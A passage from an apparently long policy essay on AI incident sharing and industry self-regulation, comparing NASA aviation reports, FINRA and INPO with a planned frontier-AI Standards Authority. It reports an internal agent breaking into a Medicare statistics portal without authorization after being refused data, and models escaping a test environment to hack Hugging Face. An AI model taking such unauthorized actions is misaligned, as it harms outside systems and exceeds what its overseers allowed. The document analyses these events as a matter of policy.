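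2. Analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read the report. If it describes a continuing hazard, such as a confusing chart, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it, without naming the reporter.
3. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up details.
4. NASA stamps the identity strip with the date and returns it to the reporter. It keeps no record of the name, so the reporter holds the only proof of who sent the report.
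5. NASA removes names, employers and exact dates from the reports it analyses in full, and puts them in a public database.

Reporters also get legal protection, which gives pilots a personal incentive to report quickly. An FAA regulation bars the agency from using the reports to punish people, except for reports of accidents or crimes, which NASA passes on with the reporter's name. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it may still record it, but it waives the fine or suspension if, among other conditions, the pilot broke the rule inadvertently, sent NASA a report within ten days and had a clean record for the previous five years.

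NASA receives roughly 100,000 aviation safety reports a year and has received more than two million since 1976. The reports are better for finding hazards than for measuring how often they occur. If reports of pilots lining up with the wrong runway double, pilots may be making the mistake more often, or they may have read about it and started reporting it more often.

The recipient's neutrality matters because a regulator can punish people who report their own mistakes, and an industry body has reasons to play down incidents that embarrass its members. NASA has aviation expertise but doesn't license pilots or run an airline. Among the possible hosts for AI incident data, the Frontier Model Forum is independent of regulators, but six labs fund and oversee it. CAISI is independent of the labs but belongs to the Commerce Department, so a lab might fear that its reports would be shared with other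 parts of the government. A university or non-profit would avoid both problems, but a court could order it to hand over its files unless a law protected them.

Aviation also has the advantage that NASA's reports come from individuals, whereas a lab's incident report is a company's account of itself. No choice of host can reproduce that advantage. A host could accept reports from individual AI researchers without going through cautious company lawyers. But if only eight people worked on the training run, their manager could easily guess who wrote the report.

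### Hiding one lab among six

The table compares two hypothetical incident reports, one that any of 60,000 airline pilots could have written and one that any of six AI labs could have written. Both omit names but keep a few details that readers would find useful. The proportions are invented.

| Detail in the pilot's report | Pilots who fit | Detail in the lab's report | Labs that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
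| None | 60,000 | None | 6 |
| Flew a common type of jet (1 in 4) | 15,000 | The agent had live internet access during training (4 of 6) | 4 |
| Was the first officer (1 in 2) | 7,500 | The agent was doing long research tasks (2 of the 4) | 2 |
| Was landing at a large western airport (1 in 10) | 750 | The lab found the event while reviewing old training runs (1 of the 2) | 1 |

The pilot could still be any of 750 people, but the lab can be identified. Each yes-or-no detail that divides a group evenly halves the number of candidates, so identifying one member of a group of *N* takes about log₂ *N* such details. That is about 16 for 60,000 pilots and fewer than three for six labs.

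If the lab removed all three details, it could report only that an agent did something unexpected, which would be too vague to help anyone. Aviation reports can omit identifying facts and keep the lesson because thousands of pilots fly the same aircraft into the same airports. At a frontier lab, the lesson may depend on the unusual product or training method that identifies the lab.

One remedy is to delay sharing the report. After six months, the product it describes may be public and the incident less embarrassing, although readers could still guess which lab sent it. But if the other labs each release a model every quarter, they will each have launched two more without the warning. Delay therefore suits a detailed study of an incident if the labs have already received its urgent lessons.

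Aggregation hides labs' identities better, but it needs enough cases. Suppose each of six labs has a 30% chance of seeing a given type of failure in any quarter, independently of the others. The host publishes a count only if at least three labs contributed cases, because with only two, each could subtract its own cases from the total and learn the other's. The host could publish in only about 26% of quarters. If it switched to yearly totals, each lab's chance of having a case would rise to 76%, and the host could publish in about 97% of years. An annual count would show which failures were common, but engineers would learn very little from it about how to prevent them.

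A trusted intermediary could do more, because its analysts would know who sent the report and could ask follow-up questions. They would then send all six labs a check to run instead of an account of the incident. For example, they might tell every lab to search its training records for agents that ran commands on outside servers after a website refused them data. The sender would receive the same message, so its reaction wouldn't identify it. The other labs would learn what to look for, but much less about which lab had found it.

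Anonymity will sometimes fail, because engineers talk and change jobs. The labs should probably assume that rivals will often identify the sender, and rely more on limiting what anyone can do with the information. A lab can tolerate being recognised if rivals can't use its report to win customers and litigants can't use it as evidence. Nuclear operators, also a small group, review one another's plants by name.

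### What existing databases and laws cover

The AI Incident Database, which a non-profit has run in public since 2020, collects accounts of harm mostly from the press. The OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, has an automated monitor that searches news stories for AI incidents and hazards. Both help show what has gone wrong in public, but neither can list an event that a company has kept to itself. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page lists an OpenAI agent's June 2026 breach of a Medicare statistics portal as incident 1707, under the date it happened, although the public didn't hear about it until September.

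MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, comes closer to the aviation model. Its AI incident sharing scheme, launched in 2024, takes confidential submissions, removes identifying details and passes the results to contributors. MITRE also pools safety data from rival American airlines for the FAA. The AI scheme mostly concerns attacks on AI systems that organisations already use, so handling reports of labs' own agents misbehaving in training would be new to it.

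Some labs publish incidents themselves. The Future of Life Institute lists reports by Anthropic from March and August 2025 on people who tried to misuse Claude. Reports of catching misuse make a lab look vigilant, so they are easier to publish than an account of its own agent breaking into a website.

The main reporting laws for frontier models cover more serious events:

| Law | What a lab must report | Deadline | Recipient |
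|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control, or theft of or tampering with a model's weights, that causes death or injury; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in urgent cases |
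| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar incidents | 72 hours after the lab determines that one happened | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, whose duties for the most capable general-purpose models began in August 2025 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office |

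These definitions sometimes make it hard for labs to tell whether they must report an event. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI told the EU about an event that the act may not have required it to report. Such over-reporting does little harm while it is rare, and a company under investigation may see it as an easy way to protect itself.

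A voluntary host could supplement these laws by collecting reports of near misses, most of which fall below the legal thresholds, and by warning other labs. The laws require labs to report to an authority, but none requires them to tell their competitors. California will publish an annual summary starting in 2027, without naming companies, but that is far too slow to help other labs fix the same problem.

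### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it turned to a Medicare statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which administers the public health insurance scheme. The agent found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without a password, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

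Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) adds some later dates from press reports.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
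| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public | 84 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in their daily check of the inbox | 85 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells Australia's signals intelligence agency | 89 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute know | 93 |
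| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | 96 |

For the first 55 days, the main problem was detection. OpenAI found the breach only because another incident had prompted it to review old training and evaluation runs. In that incident, in July, its models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A reporting deadline would not have shortened those 55 days, because OpenAI did not yet know about the breach.

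The delay over the following 29 days was OpenAI's choice. The company says it meant to send a detailed account after finishing its investigation, and concedes that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A 72-hour deadline running from 12 August would have brought the notice forward by 26 days, and a 15-day deadline by 14. Existing laws probably wouldn't have imposed either deadline, because nobody was hurt, the damage wasn't irreversible, and California's deception clause concerns models that deceive their own developer. The incident was minor by those standards, but a safety exchange should carry this kind of warning.

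Australia's procedures caused a further delay after the email arrived. The message described a "security vulnerability". The server did have one, but it mattered less than the agent that had exploited it without being told to. Services Australia's staff spent several days checking the flaw, as they would for a tip from any security researcher. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures worked for malicious hacking but were not designed to spot a novel incident like this one. The Forum's brief had warned in May that a body able to receive reports may still be unable to act on them.

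The published timelines mention no warning to rival labs. OpenAI could have sent one privately through the Forum, whose agreement covers dangerous abilities such as cyberattack and autonomous action, but the agreement doesn't appear to require it. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that AI executives were publicly pressing OpenAI that month to explain how the Hugging Face attack had happened. This also hints that private channels weren't meeting the demand for information, but it is weak evidence about the Forum, because executives at companies outside it would have had no other way to ask.

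An early warning would have been useful because OpenAI wasn't the only lab with the problem. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, other AI companies disclosed troubling incidents too, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). PM&C's review mentions comparable cases at Anthropic. If OpenAI had told a host in mid-August what to search for, five other labs could have begun checking their records about a month before Australia heard anything.

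According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents by late September. If labs sent 20,000 of these to a host and an analyst spent half an hour on each, the work would take 10,000 hours, or about a year's work for six people. That is affordable, and NASA handles several times as many reports. But the analysts would need to recognise the few dozen incidents that the other labs should hear about the same day.

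Disclosure also had legal consequences. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general opened an investigation of OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and had served it with a subpoena by 2 October. A regulator is entitled to ask questions about an AI system that attacks another company, but other labs' lawyers will have noticed that an investigation followed disclosure.

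On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One is to consider mandatory AI safety reporting with fixed deadlines, which would cover misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. Another is to explore ways to encourage timely reports of incidents and near misses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). These might include protections like those in Australia's cybersecurity law, which limits how the government may use what companies tell it about an attack. The government also plans an AI safety regulator with power to impose financial penalties, according to the Associated Press's *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The government expects to introduce legislation in 2027.

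The review also suggests exploring a new crime for companies whose models cause harm they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. A company that reports a near miss might then provide evidence that it knew its precautions were weak. Aviation handles this conflict by protecting reports of honest mistakes, but not of crimes or accidents. Australia could do the same, but it would have to define the crime narrowly enough that a lab could tell whether its conduct was criminal before reporting it.

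A parliamentary committee wants the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). This would reduce reliance on the companies' candour. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. Resident experts might have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI and Australia learning of the breach, but they would have needed good monitoring tools to shorten the 55 days before that.

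The obligations that the Australian government says it will consider include rapid notice of incidents to the government but not to other labs. Warnings to other labs would still depend on a voluntary exchange or on Australian officials passing them along.

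## How rules are checked and enforced: certification and self-regulatory bodies

Standards bodies usually can't fine a lab that breaks their rules, as Australia's planned AI regulator could. ISO publishes standards but certifies nobody, and W3C cannot stop a browser maker from ignoring a specification. Weak enforcement is enough for a network standard, which firms want to follow anyway. But somebody outside the standards body has to give labs a reason to comply with a rule that they must test for dangerous capabilities.

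### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Companies can pay an outsider to confirm that they follow a standard. For AI, the main international standard of this kind is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It describes a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and records a company uses to control its AI work.

A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body. Its auditors first read the company's documents, then interview staff and sample records to see whether people do what the documents require. A certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. An accreditation body, such as the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States, checks that the auditors are competent. Since 2025, a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set out what auditors of AI management systems must know.

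The company still chooses and pays its auditor. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare labs that fund their own evaluators to banks that paid agencies to rate their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. Accreditation helps, since an agency that certifies anyone who pays can lose its accreditation. But an auditor who wants repeat business still has a reason to be lenient.

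Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. To earn one, a company must assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, choose controls, monitor whether they work and correct failures. The standard does not limit how dangerous a model may be or prescribe any tests. Auditors review the company's records and do not run the model.

An audit that checks whether labs followed their written procedures can give the worse result to the lab with the safer model. Suppose one lab's procedure requires a committee to approve any model that scores above 60% on a virology test. A new model scores 72%, and the committee meets, approves the release and files its minutes, so the lab has followed its procedure. A second lab's model scores 5%, but the auditor records a failure because nobody can find the minutes.

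So the certificate is evidence about a lab's management but almost none about dangerous capabilities. It is still useful, because a lab with orderly records can go back through old training runs, which is how OpenAI found the Medicare breach. But a certificate may cover only a single product or division, and the agent in that breach was internal. A buyer who wants to know whether a lab controls its unreleased models has to check whether the certificate's scope statement includes them.

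Nguyen and colleagues, who include former chief AI advisers at two US government agencies, would keep the emphasis on process by certifying a lab's procedures and continuous monitoring. They argue that nobody can yet measure frontier models well enough to certify one, because tests become too easy and a certified model soon changes. They would describe any early test results as provisional. This is a good argument for ISO-style certificates, provided someone independent also tests the models. Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing RAND, a research institute with long experience of classified work, with a civil liberties group.

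A more specific standard may come. In June, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited companies, academics and civil society to work on a framework for the most advanced general-purpose models, including their biological and cyber risks. The committee responsible for the framework belongs to INCITS, an American standards organisation for information technology. If the framework named the tests a lab must run and who must see the results, an auditor could check much more than whether the minutes exist.

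### Customers, insurers and laws

Certificates matter when someone with power asks for them, most often a customer. A bank, for example, can refuse to buy from an uncertified supplier. Governments are bigger customers, and Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, suggests that federal agencies buy only from developers that follow standards approved by CAISI. But customers have leverage only over the products they buy, and as Cihon noticed, these don't include a lab's internal tests.

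Insurers can also insist on good practice by charging careless companies more or refusing to cover them. This works well for factory fires, which are common enough to price, but badly for a catastrophe that has never happened and would cost more than the company is worth. If a lab worth $500 billion caused $5 trillion of damage, it could lose at most $500 billion, so it has no financial reason to buy cover for the rest unless someone requires it to.

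Laws can be linked to standards weakly or strongly. The EU's presumption of compliance is a fairly strong link. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, named ISO/IEC 42001 as one benchmark for a reasonable risk policy. California's approach is more useful for frontier labs. Its 2025 act requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, explain how they build recognised standards and industry best practice into it, and comply with it. A lab that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a frontier lab, but it allows the state's attorney general to enforce what would otherwise be a voluntary promise.

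### FINRA

Most of the 2026 proposals for an AI standards body copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates about 3,300 American brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that makes and enforces rules for its members. Thomas points out that Congress has used the same model for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

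Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must by law belong to FINRA, so expulsion more or less puts a firm out of business. Members fund FINRA and its staff draft the rules, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve any new rule. The SEC can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's rules without being asked.

According to Thomas, FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm. A majority is 12 votes, so the industry governors need at least two public votes to pass anything, and the public governors can act alone only if all 12 agree.

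FINRA's examiners inspect firms and refer suspected violations to its enforcement staff. Most firms settle. The rest get a hearing and can then appeal within FINRA, to the SEC and finally to a federal court. FINRA's largest fine, in 2021, was $57 million against the trading app Robinhood, which also had to repay customers more than $12 million. In March 2025 FINRA fined two Robinhood companies another $26 million. Its fines in 2024 totaled roughly $60 million, or about $18,000 per member firm. The threat of suspension or expulsion deters many brokers who wouldn't be deterred by fines of that size alone.

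FINRA has also faced legal challenges over its power to expel members. According to the Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*, the D.C. Circuit objected in 2024 to expulsions that took effect before the SEC had reviewed them. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a district court rejected a broader challenge by a broker, Alpine Securities. American courts let a private body punish companies under federal law only if a government agency can review its actions.

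A regulator can have all these powers and fail to use them. A 2009 review for FINRA's board found that FINRA staff had received credible warnings from at least five sources about Allen Stanford, who ran a $7 billion fraud, but had not properly investigated the suspect investments. An AI body with the same powers could also miss the lab that most needed investigating.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

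In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread what was happening but recovered in time. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there had not heard the lesson from Davis-Besse, and part of the reactor core melted.

The US nuclear power industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the country belongs to it. Roughly every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies' plants spends about two weeks at each site. It watches operators, maintenance crews and training sessions, then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

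INPO gives the grades to the plant's chief executive rather than publishing them. They also come up at an annual meeting in front of the other chief executives, which is apparently embarrassing for whoever did worst. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the operators, also receives the grades and takes them into account when it sets premiums, so a bad grade costs the operator money. The insurer requires its policyholders to belong to INPO.

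Peer pressure was not enough at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant. For years INPO criticised how the plant was run, but the owner changed little until a regulator with the power to close the plant intervened. In March 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment, and the company's two top executives left in early 1988. The plant stayed shut for about two years.

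Nuclear operators have another, financial reason to care about each other's safety. Under a federal liability law, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, every operator must contribute up to roughly $160 million for each reactor it owns. A company with ten reactors could owe about $1.6 billion for another company's accident. AI labs lack this incentive because no law makes Anthropic, for example, pay for an accident at OpenAI.

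Nuclear operators also competed much less than AI labs do. In 1979 most American utilities had a monopoly in their own territory, so a utility could teach its neighbour a better maintenance routine without losing customers. If Google's engineers inspected OpenAI's training process for two weeks, they would also learn things that could help Google compete. An AI version of INPO would probably need full-time inspectors or people who had left the industry, and it would lose some of the current expertise that makes peer review useful.

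After the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, a presidential commission recommended that the oil industry create an institute like INPO for offshore drilling. It warned against putting the institute inside the American Petroleum Institute (API), which lobbies for oil companies. But in 2011 the API set up the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organization.

### Hassabis's proposal and the stalled order

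By the summer of 2026, the US government was improvising its regulation of frontier models. In June, export controls forced Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners at first. An executive order that month gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing advanced models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Thomas had proposed a self-regulatory body for AI like FINRA in April, and Google published its own version in June.

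On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, set out a detailed plan. The US would establish a standards body modelled on FINRA, with federal oversight and funding mostly from industry. As Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, describes it, the process would go like this:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks. Any model that scores above the thresholds counts as frontier, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights are public. Weaker models are exempt.
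2. The developer voluntarily hands over a frontier model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests it for cyber, biological and other dangerous capabilities, and for signs of deception, with help from federal agencies and national laboratories. It updates the tests perhaps every quarter.
4. Once the tests prove reliable, passing them becomes a condition of release in the US.
5. If the danger grows, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

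Labs would help write the early tests, and the body would later write its own and keep them secret. Thirty days is probably too short for an uplift study, so the hardest evidence would have to come from the lab or arrive after release.

The essay promises a board that "includes" independent experts. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis went further, envisioning an independent majority filled with winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Thomas would rather have governors with "judgment, political savvy, and adversarial-oversight skills". Thomas is surely right that a famous scientist may not be good at catching a company that is hiding something.

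Hassabis hoped to have the body working by the end of the year. Amodei preferred an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with its own power to block unsafe models. But according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all wanted outside testing before release and a body that could limit access to models it judged too dangerous.

*US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Thomas doubts that the SEC could judge biological or cyber tests, and would build a supervisor out of CAISI instead. But CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

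A draft executive order to create the new body never got enough support inside the Trump administration. It was effectively dead by the end of the summer, according to the Chinese news agency Cailian Press (财联社, *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”*, 2026). One reason may have been opposition from other technology companies. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026). 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, adds Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to the opponents and says the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

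### What is known about the Standards Authority

Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been meeting as a working group since July. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Almost nothing else is on the record. The other details come from unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September. The table draws on that report, partly through the two Chinese accounts of it.

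| Subject | Reported in September 2026 | Not decided, or not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Name and launch | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early 2027 | The name was tentative and the date a hope |
| Government role | None | Whether a later law would add one |
| Functions | Support outside testing before release; write rules for reporting incidents; spell out how labs should keep their voluntary safety promises; certify auditors | The content of any standard |
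| Leadership | Names discussed for the top posts included Sriram Krishnan, Arati Prabhakar, Condoleezza Rice and David Friedberg | Who would take the jobs; the group had not approached everyone on its list |
| Scientific advisers | Names included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI | The same |
| Membership | Meta and many open-model developers would probably escape the first round of evaluations | Who may join, and what counts as a frontier model |
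| Testing | Some in the group thought CAISI lacked the resources and wanted extra tests | Whether the Authority would test models itself, and how it would divide the work with CAISI |
| Powers | None described | Penalties, appeals and guaranteed access to models |

Krishnan advised Trump on technology, Prabhakar advised Biden, and Rice was George W. Bush's secretary of state. The list suggests the companies want someone both parties in Washington will listen to. Cailian Press reports that they had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive. Christiano also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so he would probably not qualify as a public governor under FINRA's definition, although he could still give good advice.

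### How much of FINRA or INPO it would have

People describe the planned Authority as a FINRA for AI, but the reported plan leaves out most of what makes FINRA work.

| Feature | FINRA | INPO | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies join? | Yes, by law | Not by law, but their insurer requires it | No |
| Who approves the rules? | The SEC | INPO, above a legal minimum set by the regulator | The Authority |
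| Who sits on the board? | A public majority | Industry executives | Undecided |
| Who inspects? | Its own examiners | Staff and peers from other plants | Certified auditors; its own role is undecided |
| What happens to a bad performer? | Fine, suspension or expulsion | Embarrassment and higher premiums | Nothing announced |
| Who stands behind it? | The SEC | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Nobody yet |

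A body that writes standards and certifies auditors looks more like the system around ISO/IEC 42001 than like FINRA. It could still be valuable, because each lab now decides which outsiders are qualified to test its models. A common register of competent auditors would make it harder to hire a lenient one, especially if the Authority removed auditors who missed problems. But the labs would pay both the auditors and the body that certifies them.

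A lab could also refuse to let the auditors in, as it can now. Nguyen and colleagues would tie money and access together in multi-year contracts that cover internal models too, so that a lab can't quietly withdraw either one. The three founders could sign such contracts now, without waiting for Congress, and if they don't, it will be hard to believe that they want to be inspected.

The contracts could also require a lab to pay if it released a model that had failed an audit. A joint promise to delay releases would still carry an antitrust risk. As a temporary workaround, Thomas proposes that the president sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, an industrial preparedness law that can shield participants from antitrust liability. Thomas thinks legislation is essential for permanent powers.

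State law is probably the quickest way for an Authority without federal backing to get some outside enforcement. If each founder wrote the Authority's standards into the safety framework it publishes in California, breaking them would violate state law. The maximum penalty is low, but a state attorney general would be checking compliance. A founder that resigned from the Authority would still be bound by the standards until it publicly rewrote its framework and explained why.

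INPO's methods need even less law. The Authority could send a team into each lab every year, grade how it handles dangerous models, and read the grades to all three chief executives in one room. But no regulator can close a lab that gets a bad grade, no insurer will charge it more, and its rivals might welcome the result.

Thomas is more optimistic about self-enforcement, arguing that each rule burdens some companies more than others, so some member will always want it enforced against its rivals. That seems right with thousands of brokers. With three labs, each knows that if it reports a rival this month, the rival may report it next month, so it is easiest for all of them to ignore violations. Full-time staff who answer to an independent board would be less tempted to do so, but they would be expensive. Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year. At that rate,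 a testing staff of 100 would cost $100 million a year before computing costs, while the Frontier Model Forum's entire operating revenue in 2025 would have covered only three engineers.

### Whether self-regulation is enough

Criticism of the plan began before anyone had published the details. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it, as Stan reports. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, argues that developers who might benefit from weak oversight "cannot write the rules that bind them". ARI wants mandatory standards, ultimately set by the government. It cites developers weakening their safety commitments over the past year and allegedly reinterpreting requirements they had set for themselves. The head of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, separately complains that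 the biggest labs are forming a cartel.

According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum made the more cynical point that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new organisation, whether or not it solves anything. The three founders of the planned Authority already belong to the Forum, so they should be able to explain what the Authority would do that the Forum could not, and certifying auditors would be a decent answer.

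OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, has come closest to replying for the founders. In Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), Lehane said it was "better to try to work together to prioritize safety", and cited airlines as an industry whose companies cooperate on safety. He spoke nine days before the reports of a body without government oversight, so he was defending cooperation in general. Anthropic and Google did not immediately comment.

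Airlines share safety data under a regulator that can ground their planes, so the airline comparison does not help the case for self-regulation. Lehane seemed to accept that cooperation needs law behind it, saying that OpenAI would support bipartisan bills on catastrophic risk and adding, "Whatever we can get through."

The founders' best defence is that they asked for federal oversight first and didn't get it. If the choice is between a voluntary body and none, a voluntary body is better, and a later law could use its tests and auditors. Hassabis's plan also had a voluntary stage, but it came with a federal supervisor and a route to compulsory testing. The September plan keeps only the voluntary stage. The White House was waiting for the companies to agree, while the companies said they would welcome a law, and Bloomberg's reporters thought Congress was unlikely to pass one before the end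 of the year.

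## How standards bodies are captured

The three labs planning the Standards Authority would write rules for themselves and perhaps for their competitors. A standards body is captured when the companies it ought to constrain, or one faction of them, control its decisions. This can happen without bribery or even rule-breaking. Companies have packed votes, misused committee posts and worn down opponents who had less money, and at least one government agency seems to have inserted a weakness into a standard.

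### Packing the vote

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private American organisation, publishes an electrical code that most states adopt as law. In 1980 its members had to decide whether to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls. One of the association's technical panels had approved a proposal from a manufacturer, Indian Head, so it needed only a simple majority at the annual meeting.

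Allied Tube, the largest American producer of steel conduit, and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, Allied alone recruited 155, including a sales director's wife. The steel companies spent over $100,000 on fees and travel. Group leaders with walkie-talkies told the recruits when to vote, and none of the recruits spoke. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted, it would have passed by 390 to 164 without them.

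The association's board rejected Indian Head's appeal because the steel companies had circumvented the rules without breaking them. A jury agreed that Allied had broken no rule and found that it partly believed plastic was unsafe, but also found that it had subverted the process. The jury awarded $3.8 million in damages, which antitrust law triples. In 1988 the Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that Allied could not claim the immunity that protects lobbying. The Court said that following an association's rules does not by itself make such conduct lawful, because the rules may be too weak to stop biased members.

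Justice White, dissenting, warned that companies would now hesitate to raise honest safety objections, because they could be sued if they prevailed. The same worry applies to a lab that sincerely believes a competitor's open-weight model is dangerous.

In December 2006, the industry association Ecma International submitted Office Open XML (OOXML), Microsoft's format for documents and spreadsheets, to ISO and the IEC under a fast-track procedure. Microsoft's campaign for the format involved national standards bodies around the world. Shortly before Sweden's standards body voted, 23 companies joined it, all of them Microsoft partners according to eWeek's *Expert*. Microsoft said that one employee had improperly offered two partners help in return for joining, then withdrawn the offer. According to BetaNews' *Swedish Standards Vote on OOXML Declared Invalid, SIS to Abstain* (2007), Microsoft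 also said that IBM had urged companies to join. The Swedish body annulled its yes vote and abstained.

Eleven countries also changed their voting status at the last minute, according to *OOXML loses a battle* (Edge, 2007). The draft still failed both of ISO's tests in September 2007, with 53% of participating members' votes in favour and 26% of all votes against, according to an ISO statement in Cover Pages' *Vote Closes on Draft ISO/IEC DIS 29500 Standard* (2007). The national bodies had sent 3,500 comments, covering just over 1,000 separate issues. Delegates had five days in Geneva to deal with them all, so they discussed the priorities and voted on the rest. Countries then had 30 days to change their votes. The draft passed in March 2008, with 75% of participating members' votes in favour and 14% of all votes against (ISO, 2008).

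The late upgrades may have decided the result. ISO counted 41 participating members. If 40 of them voted, 75% approval means 30 in favour and ten against. If all eleven newcomers voted yes, then without them the draft would have had 19 of 29 votes, or 65.5%, just short of the two-thirds needed. But if even one of them voted no, the draft would have passed without them.

Many of the countries that newly joined the committee for document formats seem to have cared only about the vote on OOXML, though countries can have good reasons to join a committee when it takes up something important. Updegrove's *OOXML Payback Time as Global Standards Work in SC 34* (2007) reports that by the end of September, only seven of the committee's 38 participating members had answered a new ballot that needed 20 responses. Updegrove, a lawyer who opposed OOXML, blamed the newcomers. A reader replied that two of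 the three failed ballots would have failed among the older members too, so the committee probably already had a problem with apathy.

### Misusing a committee post

In 1971, two committee members did serious damage with a single letter, without the hundreds of people it takes to pack a meeting. A heating boiler can explode if it runs short of water, so it needs a device that cuts off the fuel. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices, but a small competitor, Hydrolevel, won an important customer with a version that waited briefly before cutting off the fuel.

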